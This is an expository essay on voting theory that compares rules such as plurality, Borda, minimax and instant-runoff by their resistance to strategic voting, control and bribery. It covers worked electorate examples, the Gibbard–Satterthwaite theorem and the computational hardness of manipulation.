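# Resistance to strategic voting, control and bribery as a ground for choosing a voting rule

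## Voting rules and three ways to attack an election

A voting rule is a procedure for choosing a winner from a group's ballots. With three or more candidates, different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Scholars have argued over which rule is best at least since the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda proposed rival methods in the late eighteenth century. Much of the argument concerns what a rule does when everybody votes honestly. Another ground for choosing a rule is how well it resists attempts to exploit it.

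A voter, an official or an outsider can attack an election. In manipulation, voters cast insincere ballots in the hope of getting a winner they prefer. In control, the person running the election changes who stands or who votes, while the ballots stay honest. In bribery, someone uses money to change other people's ballots. Researchers in computational social choice, which combines computer science and voting theory, treat these as the standard attacks on any kind of election. *Skating System Unveiled* (2025) describes all three and studies control in the method that ballroom dancing tournaments use to combine judges' rankings.

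Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every non-trivial voting rule for three or more candidates is sometimes open to manipulation, so choosing one means comparing rules that fail in different situations. Two electorates of a hundred voters each are enough to show why this comparison is difficult.

### Ballots and rules

Suppose each voter can rank all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. A profile is the full list of those rankings. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) presents it as a table with one row for each voter. A sincere ballot reports the voter's true preferences. The ballot A>B>C ranks A first, B second and C last.

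The simplest voting rules tally each candidate's positions on the ballots. Under plurality, the candidate ranked first on the most ballots wins. The Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them on a ballot, so with three candidates each ballot gives 2, 1 and 0 points, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Under veto, also called anti-plurality, the candidate ranked last on the fewest ballots wins.

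Approval voting and range voting do not use rankings. Under approval voting, each voter approves of as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Under range voting, each voter scores every candidate on a fixed scale, say 0 to 100, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A ranking does not determine a sincere approval ballot, since a voter with the preferences A>B>C can honestly approve of A alone or of both A and B. In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) assume that a sincere voter approves of every candidate they consider at least average, but concede that the literature has not agreed on how sincere voters choose whom to approve.

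Other rules proceed in rounds. In the two-round system, the two candidates with the most first places meet in a runoff. Instant-runoff voting (IRV), also called Hare or the alternative vote, needs only one ranked ballot from each voter. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on it, until one candidate is left. With three candidates and sincere ballots, the two rules elect the same candidate, ties aside. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) states that plurality, the two-round system and IRV are the most widely used rules in large political elections for a single post.

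The last group starts from head-to-head comparisons. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate when voters compare only those two. There may be no such candidate, because majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Condorcet rules all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. When there is none, minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Condorcet-IRV elects the IRV winner. Green-Armytage's *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections* describes four variants of this last idea, which can disagree only when there are at least four candidates.

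### False ballots in electorate 1

Call the following profile electorate 1.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 46 | A>B>C |
| 44 | B>A>C |
| 10 | C>B>A |

B beats A by 54 to 46 and C by 90 to 10 in head-to-head contests, so B is the Condorcet winner. Plurality still elects A, who has 46 first-place votes against 44 for B and 10 for C.

C's voters like that result least. If all ten rank B first, B has 54 first places and wins, though three of them would be enough. This strategy is called compromising, which means ranking an acceptable candidate above one's favourite to stop someone worse. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, gives a similar example, in which a left-wing and a left-of-centre candidate split the vote and let a right-wing candidate win. He identifies the strategy with the everyday practice of voting for the lesser of two evils.

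Under the Borda rule, B wins without any such help, with 144 points to 136 for A and 20 for C. Now A's voters have a reason to vote strategically. They already rank A first, so they can't raise A's score, but they can lower B's. If all 46 of them vote A>C>B, B falls to 98 points, C rises to 66, and A wins with its original 136. Nine of them would be enough. This tactic is called burying, which means ranking a strong rival below candidates one likes less to make the rival lose. If all 46 cast the same false ballots under veto, A also wins, because B goes from no last places to 46 while A has only 10.

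Minimax also elects B, and burying defeats B there too. Once A's voters have moved C above B, C beats B by 56 to 44, while B still beats A by 54 to 46 and A still beats C by 90 to 10. There is no longer a Condorcet winner, so minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. A wins because its worst defeat has 54 voters on the other side, compared with 56 for B and 90 for C. At least 45 of A's 46 voters have to join in, because with 44 the worst defeats of A and B are equally large.

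IRV also elects B when everyone votes sincerely, and A's voters cannot change that. IRV eliminates C, which has 10 first places, and transfers those ballots to B, who beats A by 54 to 46. A's 46 voters would lose any final between A and B however they voted, so they would have to get B eliminated in the first round. They cannot change B's 44 first places. To put B last, A and C would each need more than 44 first places, or at least 90 ballots in total, but A's and C's voters together number 56. C's voters cannot do better either, since C never has more than 10 first places.

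Condorcet-IRV resists burial here for nearly the same reason. A's voters can bury B and create the same majority cycle as under minimax, but the rule then elects the IRV winner, who is still B on the altered ballots.

B is what Durand calls a Super Condorcet Winner, a candidate with more than the average share of first places in the full field and in every smaller field that includes them. B has 44 of 100 first places in the full field, where the average is a third, and 54 and 90 in the two pairs, where the average is a half. When such a candidate exists, IRV elects them and no group can profit from false ballots. Suppose a group wants to replace B with a challenger. While the challenger is still in the count, the voters who like B best among the remaining candidates prefer B to the challenger, so they do not belong to the group. Their ballots keep B above the average, and IRV never eliminates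 a candidate who is above the average.

In these examples a whole group changes its ballots together. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) uses the usual definition, under which a rule is open to coalitional manipulation in a profile if some group of voters could change the winner by changing their ballots, and all of them truly prefer the new winner to the sincere one. The group may be of any size, and the definition does not require that its members know of each other or that the other voters fail to respond.

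If W is the sincere winner and a group of voters wants Q instead, compromising means ranking Q higher and burying means ranking W lower. Green-Armytage finds that together these seem to account for most of the possible false ballots, though not all. Burying cannot work under plurality, the two-round system or IRV. A plurality ballot carries only a first choice, and under IRV the rankings below Q are counted only after Q has been eliminated, when they can no longer help Q.

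### Control and bribery in the same electorate

An organiser who wants B to win under plurality can keep C off the ballot, which is easier than persuading C's voters to compromise. B then beats A by 54 to 46, with every voter voting sincerely. The Borda rule, minimax and IRV elect B with or without C.

Removing an option to change the result of a vote is an old manoeuvre. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, describe a Roman Senate vote in AD 105, which Pliny the Younger recorded in a letter. The senators were choosing between acquittal, banishment and death for a group of prisoners. Acquittal, which Pliny favoured, had the most supporters but no majority. An advocate of harsh punishment then withdrew the proposal of death, its supporters moved to banishment, and banishment won. The opposite move is to add a candidate who draws votes from a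 rival. The handbook mentions the common speculation that Ralph Nader's presence in the 2000 American presidential election kept Al Gore from winning, although this could have happened without an organiser planning it.

*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) lists the standard forms of control as adding, deleting or partitioning either candidates or voters. Partitioning means splitting them into groups for a preliminary vote. Adding or deleting voters means changing who turns out. In electorate 1, keeping three of A's voters away from the polls would elect B under plurality, by 44 to 43. To elect A under IRV, an organiser would have to keep away nine of the 54 people who prefer B to A.

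Bribery takes fewer people than keeping voters away, because each bribed ballot moves a vote from one side to the other, while an absent voter only removes one. Under plurality, bribing two of A's voters to vote for B turns A's 46 to 44 lead into a 46 to 44 win for B. Under IRV, A loses the final to B by 54 to 46, so a briber who wants A to win needs five voters who prefer B, since four would only produce a tie. Eliminating B in the first round instead would take eighteen.

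Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, began the study of how hard it is to compute such plans. In their basic problem, the briber may change a given number of ballots. In a second version, each voter has a price and the briber has a budget. They point out that bribery resembles both other attacks, because the briber must choose whom to approach, as an organiser does, and then decide what those people should write, as a manipulating group does. For counting, it matters that members of a manipulating group must prefer the new winner, while bribed voters need not. In the example above, the two voters who elect B both prefer A. Faliszewski et al. add that they intend no moral judgment of people who take the money, and treat bribes simply as payments.

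### Electorate 2

So far IRV looks sturdier than minimax. A second profile reverses that.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A>B>C |
| 25 | B>C>A |
| 35 | C>B>A |

B is again the Condorcet winner, by 60 to 40 over A and 65 to 35 over C. But B now has 25 first places, less than a third, so it is not a Super Condorcet Winner. Under IRV, B drops out first, B's ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. This is the worst result for A's voters. If they all rank B first, B wins outright with 65. Eight of them are enough, because A then drops out first with 32 against 33 for B and 35 for C, and A's remaining ballots pass to B. An organiser could also make B win by striking A from the ballot, just as removing C had the same effect as a compromise under plurality in electorate 1.

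Minimax elects B in this electorate, and no group of voters can get a result it prefers by changing its ballots. If C's voters bury B by voting C>A>B, A beats B by 75 to 25, and B's worst defeat becomes the largest of the three. C's worst defeat still has 65 voters on the other side and A's has only 60, so the winner is A, whom C's voters like least. No other arrangement of their 35 ballots elects C, because they cannot reduce the 65 who prefer B to C or raise the number against A above 60. A's voters cannot elect A either. A has 60 voters against it in both comparisons, so B and C would each need a worse defeat than that. Both defeats would have to come from the comparison between B and C, which only one of them can lose.

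The ballots that backfire under minimax succeed under Condorcet-IRV. B wins if everyone votes sincerely, but when C's voters bury B under A, they create a cycle of majorities, so the count falls back on IRV, which elects C. Eleven such voters are enough. IRV is also vulnerable in this electorate, as expected from a proof by Green-Armytage and colleagues that, with three candidates, Condorcet-IRV and IRV are open to coalitional manipulation in exactly the same profiles. The two rules can still differ in the sincere winner and in the kind of false ballot that works.

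| Rule | Electorate 1: sincere winner | Successful manipulation | Electorate 2: sincere winner | Successful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | C's voters compromise on B | A | B's voters compromise on C |
| Borda | B | A's voters bury B, electing A | B | None |
| Veto | B | A's voters bury B, electing A | B | None |
| Minimax | B | A's voters bury B, electing A | B | None |
| Two-round system | B | None | C | A's voters compromise on B |
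| IRV | B | None | C | A's voters compromise on B |
| Condorcet-IRV | B | None | B | C's voters bury B, electing C |

Even the Borda rule, which many authors consider easy to attack, is secure in electorate 2. Neither IRV nor minimax is always safer, and anyone who ranks them by resistance has to say what they are counting and over which elections.

### What researchers disagree about

One way to compare rules is to ask whether an attack exists at all. For a single profile, the answer is yes or no, as in the table. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that every non-trivial rule can be manipulated on some profile, so this test does little to distinguish rules on manipulation. It can distinguish them on control, because some rules are immune to particular moves by an organiser.

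Even when an attack exists, it may be hard to find. Pencil and paper are enough with three candidates and a hundred voters, but the number of possible ballots grows rapidly with the number of candidates. In the late 1980s, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed that the difficulty of the computation might protect an election. For some rules, finding an attack is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every input. Much of the computer science literature calls such rules "resistant", which does not mean that attacks on them are rare.

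Researchers use the CM rate to measure how often a rule is open to coalitional manipulation, since two hand-picked electorates cannot show this. The rate is the share of profiles in a model or dataset in which such manipulation is possible. It depends on which profiles are counted, and critics of the models dispute whether real voters resemble the modelled ones.

Voters must also be able to use an opportunity to manipulate an election. Green-Armytage and colleagues study coalitions because a lone voter rarely decides a large election. In electorate 1, no single voter can change the winner under any of the rules in the table. But a coalition's members have to act together without a binding agreement and know roughly how others will vote. Durand acknowledges this difficulty as an objection to the whole concept. It is much greater in some cases than in others. Burying B takes nine of A's 46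 voters under the Borda rule and 45 under minimax, but both cases count equally toward the CM rate.

Vincent Conitzer and Toby Walsh, in their chapter of the handbook by Brandt and colleagues, describe several harms of manipulation, though they note that some writers see no reason for supporters of democracy to worry about it. Voters may desert a popular candidate because each expects the others to, ballots no longer show what people want, well-informed voters gain power over the rest, and tactics take up effort that everybody could use elsewhere. Durand adds that sincere voters feel regret when they learn afterwards that a false ballot would have served them better.

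How much harm follows depends on the attack. When C's voters compromise under plurality in electorate 1, A loses to B, whom a majority prefers to each of the other candidates, and it is hard to call that outcome a loss. Green-Armytage and colleagues accept that a single successful compromise can raise or lower the general welfare. They worry instead about habitual compromise, which makes it very hard for a third party to challenge two established ones. They expect burying to do more direct damage, but concede that its long-run effects are poorly understood, because the rules in common use give voters no reason to bury anyone. If A's voters in electorate 1 bury B under the Borda rule and B's voters respond by burying A, the totals are 92 for A, 98 for B and 110 for C. C wins, even though 90 of the 100 voters like C least.

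## Rules that leave no room for strategic voting

When A's and B's voters buried each other's candidates under the Borda rule, they elected C, whom nearly all of them liked least. They would have had no reason to do this under a strategy-proof rule. A rule is strategy-proof, or immune to manipulation, if no voter can get a winner they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other voters do. The Borda rule is not strategy-proof, and according to Grossi, Borda answered critics who pointed this out by saying that his scheme was "intended for only honest men."

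### The case for full immunity

Under a rule immune to strategic voting, voters need to know only their own preferences. A sincere ballot does at least as well as any other however the others vote, so polls and guesses about turnout have no bearing on how to vote. Grossi describes how, under other rules, a voter who expects someone else to vote strategically will adjust their own ballot, which may give the other person a reason to adjust again. Endriss (2013), in *Strategic Manipulation*, warns that if everyone votes strategically and some misjudge the others, the winner may not represent the voters' wishes at all.

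Immunity to strategic voting also removes the advantage that well-informed voters have over the rest, and it lets everyone treat the ballots as sincere. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that insincere ballots make it harder to find better candidates for the next election.

A rule that can be manipulated only occasionally does not fully secure these benefits, because voters still have to work out whether the current election can be manipulated.

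Conitzer and Walsh also mention an argument that requiring honesty should not make outcomes worse. According to the revelation principle, a result from the theory of auctions and other collective procedures, any procedure that leads strategic participants to a good equilibrium can be replaced by one in which participants are honest and the outcomes are the same. But this guarantee is weaker than immunity to strategic voting. Participants do not gain on average by lying, given what they believe about each other, though they may gain in a particular case, so voters would again depend on their beliefs about other people.

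With two candidates, simple majority voting is immune to strategic voting, since a vote for the candidate one likes less can only help that candidate. Immunity is harder to achieve with three or more candidates.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a paper of 1975, independently proved the central result. Suppose there are at least three candidates and a voting rule meets these conditions:

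- It picks exactly one winner on every profile, without using chance.
- It accepts every possible ranking from every voter.
- Every candidate wins on at least one profile.

If no single voter can manipulate the rule, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's first choice wins on every profile.

If any one of the conditions is dropped, a rule can be immune to strategic voting. A committee could ignore C and hold a majority vote between A and B, which is immune but leaves C unable to win. It could also restrict the rankings voters may hold, allow ties, or draw lots. The theorem applies whenever at least three candidates can win, so requiring that every candidate can win is stronger than necessary.

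Gibbard's result also applies to voting rules that don't use ranked ballots. He derived it from a more general theorem about procedures in which each person chooses an action and the actions together determine an outcome. Unless one person dictates or only two outcomes are possible, somebody will sometimes lack an action that is best whatever the others do. Under approval voting, for example, a voter who prefers A to B and B to C should approve of A alone if the race is between A and B, but of both A and B if it is between B and C. Either ballot may count as sincere, but the voter still has to guess which two candidates will be in contention.

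### Where the dictator comes from

One proof uses blocking, as does Grossi's version. It considers any immune rule that meets the conditions. Under such a rule, a group blocks Y with X if Y never wins when everyone in the group ranks X above Y.

1. Moving a losing candidate down a ballot never changes the winner. Suppose A wins, a voter moves another candidate down, and D wins instead. If the voter originally ranked D above A, the new ballot is a profitable lie. If the voter ranked A above D, the new ballot does too, so somebody whose true ranking was the new ballot could profit by casting the old one. Immunity excludes both cases.

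2. If everyone ranks X above Y, Y loses. Suppose Y won. Take another profile on which X wins, and move Y below X wherever it stands higher. X still wins, by step 1. Now, in both profiles, move all other candidates to the bottom of every ballot in the same order. They are all losers, so neither winner changes. But the two profiles are now identical and have different winners, which is impossible.

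3. One profile can establish that a group blocks a candidate. Suppose X wins when everyone in the group ranks X above Y and everyone else ranks Y above X. Then the group blocks Y with X on every profile. If Y won on some profile where the whole group ranked X higher, one could move X below Y on the outsiders' ballots and repeat the argument of step 2.

4. A group that blocks one candidate with another can block any candidate with any other. Suppose it blocks B with A. Let its members vote A>B>C and everyone else B>C>A. B cannot win, and C cannot win because everyone ranks B above C, so A wins. By step 3, the group blocks C with A. If its members vote C>A>B instead, C wins by similar reasoning, and the group blocks B with C. Repeating these moves covers every pair.

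5. Any group with this power contains a smaller group that has it. The whole electorate has it, by step 2. Split a group that has it into two parts. Let one part vote A>B>C, the other C>A>B, and everyone outside the group B>C>A. B cannot win, since both parts rank A above B. If A wins, the first part alone ranks A above C, so it blocks C with A. If C wins, the second part alone ranks C above B, so it blocks B with C. By step 4, whichever part it is can block every pair.

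Repeating step 5 eventually leaves a single voter. That voter's first choice blocks all the other candidates, so it always wins.

### How little manipulation the theorem requires

The theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain by voting strategically on some profile. Suppose a rule elects voter 1's first choice on every profile except one, where it elects voter 1's second choice. This rule is not a dictatorship, and voter 1 can manipulate it on that profile. The theorem classes it as manipulable, along with plurality, even though with three candidates and a hundred voters the exception is one profile out of 6^100.

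The theorem also does not show who can manipulate a rule or how easily. A voter who wants to be sure of gaining has to know how everyone else will vote, trust them not to change their minds, and work out which false ballot succeeds. Grossi calls the assumption of full information unrealistic in general, but defends it for small committees and for elections with accurate polls. He also defends it as a worst case, because people designing a rule can't know what a future manipulator will know.

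### Rules that return ties

Many rules sometimes return several winners, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem does not cover them. Whether someone can manipulate such a rule depends on how voters compare sets of tied candidates. In work published in 2000, John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz considered optimists, who judge a tie by the best candidate in it, and pessimists, who judge it by the worst. Their theorem applies when there are at least three candidates, each of whom wins outright on some profile. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain from an insincere ballot, then there is a voter whose first choice is always among the winners.

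If the rule treats all voters equally, every voter's first choice must be among the winners. In electorate 1, A, B and C would tie because each has some first places. In a large election, nearly every candidate would tie.

Conitzer and Walsh report that some rules are immune to strategic voting if voters compare tied sets in other ways. But an election for a single office needs one winner. The original theorem covers the complete procedure if officials break ties by a fixed order, and Gibbard's later theorem on voting rules that use chance covers it if they draw lots.

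Rules that produce a complete ranking instead of a winner do not avoid the problem either. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) gives a computer-aided proof that, with five or more candidates and an even number of voters, no such rule is immune to strategic voting while also treating voters equally and respecting every unanimous preference.

### Preferences along a line

Five friends are choosing the length of a walk, and their ideal lengths are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 kilometres. Of two walks that are both too short or both too long for them, each friend prefers the one closer to their ideal. Preferences like these, over options that lie along a line, are called single-peaked.

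If the friends take the mean of the reported lengths, they walk 5.6 kilometres, but the friend who wants 9 can raise the mean to 7.8 by reporting 20. If they take the median, they walk 5 kilometres, and the same exaggeration doesn't change that. That friend could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would make the walk even shorter. Similarly, a friend who wants less than 5 could move it only by reporting more than 5, which would make the walk longer. The friend who wants 5 already has the ideal walk. With an odd number of voters, the median is also the Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers it to any other length.

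In both of the earlier electorates, nobody ranks B last, so the rankings are single-peaked when the candidates are ordered A, B, C. If the hundred voters are arranged in that order by their first choices, the two in the middle both favour B, so the median rule elects B each time. Under minimax, A's voters in electorate 1 could bury B by voting A>C>B. The median rule uses only first choices, so moving B to last place on their ballots would have no effect. If they all claimed C as their favourite, they would elect C, whom they like least.

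This protection depends on voters' true preferences being single-peaked. If A's 46 voters sincerely ranked A>C>B, 41 of them could name C as their favourite and move the median from B to C, which they prefer. Conitzer and Walsh observe that nobody can make preferences single-peaked by decree, and that rejecting all other ballots only forces some voters to misreport. Grossi is more hopeful, and cites evidence that discussion sometimes makes preferences single-peaked. The median seems best suited to choices that vary in one respect, such as a tax rate or the site of a building along a road, whereas candidates for office usually differ in several.

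A wider restriction requires only that a Condorcet winner exist. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) cites strong evidence that real elections usually have one. When the number of voters is odd, electing the Condorcet winner is immune to strategic voting as long as every profile under consideration has one. The paper proves that essentially no wider restriction allows an attractive immune rule. But the immunity holds only if there is still a Condorcet winner after voters cast false ballots. Burying can prevent this, as it did under minimax in electorate 1, where A's voters created a cycle.

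### Drawing lots

A rule can also get around the theorem by using chance. In one such rule, every voter ranks the candidates, an official draws one ballot at random, and the first choice on that ballot wins. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter wants their true favourite at the top. In another, the official draws two candidates at random and uses the rankings to hold a majority vote between them. This rule is also immune to strategic voting, because a majority vote between two candidates is immune.

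Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every lottery scheme immune to manipulation is a random mixture of procedures in which only one person's ballot has any influence and procedures in which only two candidates can ever win. He counted a scheme as open to manipulation if a voter could raise their expected satisfaction by lying, under at least one set of preference strengths consistent with their ranking.

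In electorate 1, a random ballot elects A with probability 46 per cent, B with 44 and C with 10, even though 90 voters rank C last. Drawing a random pair does better here, electing B two times in three, A one time in three, and C never. It does worse with more candidates. With ten, even a Condorcet winner enters the final pair only one time in five. Drawing a random pair can also elect someone whom every voter ranks below another candidate, if the draw leaves out the one they prefer.

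Gibbard showed that any immune scheme that always avoids that last result must be a lottery over dictators. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015), the only such scheme that treats voters equally is the random ballot, with each voter equally likely to be chosen. However, this scheme can rule out a compromise that every voter would prefer to the lottery. Suppose half the voters rank A>B>C, the other half rank C>B>A, and all of them like B almost as much as their favourite. Everyone would rather have B for certain than an even chance of A or C, but B never wins because nobody ranks it first.

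### Whether immunity is worth the price

Gibbard judged all the lottery schemes "grossly defective" for making a community's decisions. Most people who study elections agree, and the reasons are clear for public office. Few citizens would accept a president whom nine in ten of them ranked last, or a procedure that could choose a different president if officials repeated the draw on the same ballots. A rule that ignores all but two candidates, or all but one voter, is no more attractive.

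Defenders of immunity can argue that some lotteries have merit. Conitzer and Walsh doubt that lotteries would be acceptable in many settings, but they call some of them "perhaps not entirely unreasonable". A random ballot is very easy to understand, gives every voter the same chance of deciding, and over many elections would give a minority a share of victories in proportion to its support. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* examines a stricter form of immunity, in which participants can recognise that honesty is best without working through what others might do. It finds that only random priority meets this standard while treating people equally and never choosing an outcome when another is better for some and worse for nobody. Random priority lets people choose in an order set by lot, so in an election with strict preferences it amounts to a random ballot. These arguments are stronger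 for school places or repeated small decisions than for one powerful office.

The usual response is to give up full immunity and compare degrees of resistance. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) ask how many extra copies of their sincere ballot a voter would need to do as well as with their best lie. In one of their examples, taken here with 101 voters and four candidates, one voter can change the winner under both the Borda rule and IRV with the same false ballot. Two extra sincere ballots would do as well under the Borda rule, but under IRV the voter would need 100 to be certain of doing as well however officials break ties.

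In the worst case, the Borda rule needs two fewer copies than there are candidates, however large the electorate. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every candidate win can guarantee a lower number for electorates of every size. Under plurality and IRV, the number grows with the electorate. By this measure, the Borda rule is the most resistant, although its inventor recommended it only for honest men. The measure reflects only how much a lone voter can gain in the worst case, not how often such cases arise.

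## Computational hardness as protection against false ballots

A voter who wants to profit from a false ballot has to find one that works. In the example from Berker and colleagues, one false ballot under IRV was worth a hundred extra sincere ones, but the voter had to pick it out of the 24 possible rankings of four candidates. With 20 candidates there are about 2.4 quintillion rankings, and false ballots that would work do no damage if nobody can find one before the polls close.

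Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed judging voting rules by how hard it is to compute a successful manipulation. They accepted from Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that opportunities for strategic voting exist. Earlier work had compared rules by how much a manipulator needs to know. Bartholdi and colleagues instead assumed that the manipulator had perfect information and asked how long it would take to work out an effective false ballot.

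### Fast algorithms and hard problems

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below a fixed multiple of some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. If the power is the square, doubling the size of the problem quadruples the limit. Trying every ranking does not run in polynomial time, since going from 20 candidates to 21 multiplies the work by 21.

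Some problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Suppose twelve people have formed twelve overlapping groups of three, and someone wants to choose four groups that include each person exactly once. Checking a proposed choice takes a moment, but finding one may take a long search, and the search grows quickly with the number of people. Problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time make up the class NP.

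This puzzle, called exact cover, is among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Any problem with that property is NP-hard, and it is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists.

Researchers show that a new problem is NP-hard by using a reduction, which is a quick way to translate every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. Anyone with a fast method for the new problem could then solve the known one quickly too.

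Bartholdi and colleagues turned strategic voting into a problem of this kind. The manipulator knows the candidates, the voting rule and every other ballot, and must determine whether any ballot they could cast would make a preferred candidate, P, win. The problem leaves out the manipulator's true preferences, but Conitzer and Walsh point out that a strategic voter can solve it for each candidate in turn and settle for the best one who can win.

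Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) explain in *AI's War on Manipulation* that assuming the manipulator knows all the other ballots is deliberately generous. If manipulation is hard even with full information, it should be at least as hard in more realistic conditions.

### A simple algorithm that defeats many rules

Bartholdi and colleagues first found that for many rules the problem is easy. Their algorithm fills in the manipulator's ballot from the top:

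1. Put P first.
2. For the next position, look for a remaining candidate who could take it without stopping P from winning. Put any such candidate there.
3. Repeat until the ballot is complete. If at some position no remaining candidate will do, report that P cannot win.

Algorithms like this are called greedy because they choose an option that works at each step and never revise earlier choices. Suppose five voters have cast these ballots under the Borda rule: A>P>C>B, B>A>C>P, P>A>B>C, A>P>B>C and B>P>A>C. A sixth voter's sincere ranking is P>A>B>C.

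| Candidate | Points from five ballots | With sincere ballot P>A>B>C | With greedy ballot P>B>C>A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| P | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If the sixth voter votes sincerely, A wins by a point. The greedy algorithm puts P first, which gives P 12 points. Second place is worth two points, which would take A to 13, ahead of P, but B only to 10, so the algorithm puts B second. Third place is worth one point, which would tie A with P at 12, so the algorithm puts C third and A last, a tactic called burying. P now wins by 12 to 11.

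The algorithm finds a ballot that elects P whenever one exists. Suppose it gets stuck even though some ballot would elect P. Let C be the candidate ranked highest on that ballot among those the algorithm has not placed. If the algorithm put C in the next free position, only the other unplaced candidates would be below C, and they are all below C on the successful ballot too. C would therefore score no more than on the successful ballot, where C lost to P. P, whom the algorithm puts at the top, scores at least as much as on that ballot. So the algorithm could have placed C, which contradicts the assumption that it was stuck.

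This proof works for any rule that gives each candidate a score and elects the highest, provided that the score depends only on which rivals each voter ranks below that candidate and never falls when a voter ranks more rivals below them. Plurality, veto, the Borda rule and minimax all qualify. So does Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head victories minus their defeats. Combining these scores does not make manipulation harder. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of a rule that adds a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the minimax score. With 20 candidates, the algorithm has to test at most 190 placements.

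### Two rules that resist a single voter

Copeland's rule often produces ties, and chess organisations that rank players in the same way have needed a tie-breaking method. One method favours the tied player whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. The corresponding voting rule, second-order Copeland, is quick to count, treats voters and candidates equally, and elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating it is NP-complete, even for one voter.

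The difficulty is that ranking one candidate above another can change a third candidate's tie-break score. The proof uses this to build a logic puzzle into an election. Each variable in the puzzle is either true or false, and each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. In the election, every variable becomes a pair of candidates who are tied head to head, so the last voter decides which one wins. With thirty pairs, there are more than a billion possible combinations of results. Every clause becomes a rival to P who has beaten three of these candidates and will catch up with P only if all three win their undecided contests. To elect P, the voter needs a single ballot that makes at least one of the three lose for every rival, and finding it amounts to solving the puzzle.

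Second-order Copeland is little known outside chess, so a result for IRV mattered more. In 1991, John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that deciding whether one voter can cast a ballot that makes candidate P win under IRV is NP-complete.

The greedy algorithm can go wrong under IRV at its first step, because ranking the preferred candidate, P, first is not always best. Suppose seven voters rank P>A>B, five rank A>P>B and five rank B>A>P, and that officials eliminate B if A and B tie for last place. One more voter wants P to win. If this voter ranks P first, A and B tie with five first places each and B is eliminated. B's ballots pass to A, who beats P by 10 to 8. If the voter ranks B first instead, A is eliminated, A's ballots pass to P, and P beats B by 12 to 6. The voter has to support a rival to control who meets P in the final round. With many candidates, each elimination affects the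 next, and the voter has no fixed score for judging whether a placement is safe.

*Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes* (Han, Marian and Xia, 2023) gives a proof similar to Bartholdi and Orlin's, but with several missing ballots instead of one. For the puzzle with twelve people and twelve groups, where each person is in exactly three groups, the method produces an election with 39 candidates and four missing ballots. Only P and a rival, W, can win. Each person in the puzzle corresponds to one candidate, and each group corresponds to a pair of candidates who start with the same number of first-place votes.

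The count begins by eliminating one candidate from each pair. A missing ballot can reverse one of these eliminations by ranking the threatened candidate first, which amounts to choosing a group of three people. The other candidate in the pair is then eliminated, and two of that candidate's ballots pass to each person in the group.

After twelve eliminations, P has 144 first places and W has 143. A person's candidate has 142, or 144 if the group chosen on one of the four missing ballots includes that person. If the chosen groups together include everyone, W is last and drops out, W's ballots pass to P, and P wins. If they leave somebody out, that person's candidate drops out with 142, and all those ballots pass to W, which puts W too far ahead for P to win. Finding four ballots that elect P therefore means solving the puzzle, and the ballots that succeed rank P only third.

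Bartholdi and Orlin had to fit all the choices into one ballot. Their construction, which Endriss (2009) describes in *Computational Social Choice*, needs five candidates for every group, one for every person and three others. Again only two candidates can win, and many others must stay in the count to keep transferred ballots away from the wrong one. The single ballot passes from candidate to candidate as they drop out, so its ranking has to encode the solution to the whole puzzle.

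### Coalitions and weighted votes

Later researchers asked how hard it is for a group to coordinate its ballots. They again assumed that the group has full information, and also that it can coordinate perfectly.

Betzler and colleagues and Davies and colleagues proved in 2011 that manipulating the Borda rule becomes NP-hard with a second manipulator. A lone manipulator can assign the scores from largest to smallest, giving each to a rival who can receive it without passing the preferred candidate, P. Two manipulators must each assign a full set of scores, and the combined points must not push any rival past P. The greedy algorithm finds the best ballot for one manipulator but does not always find the best pair of ballots for two.

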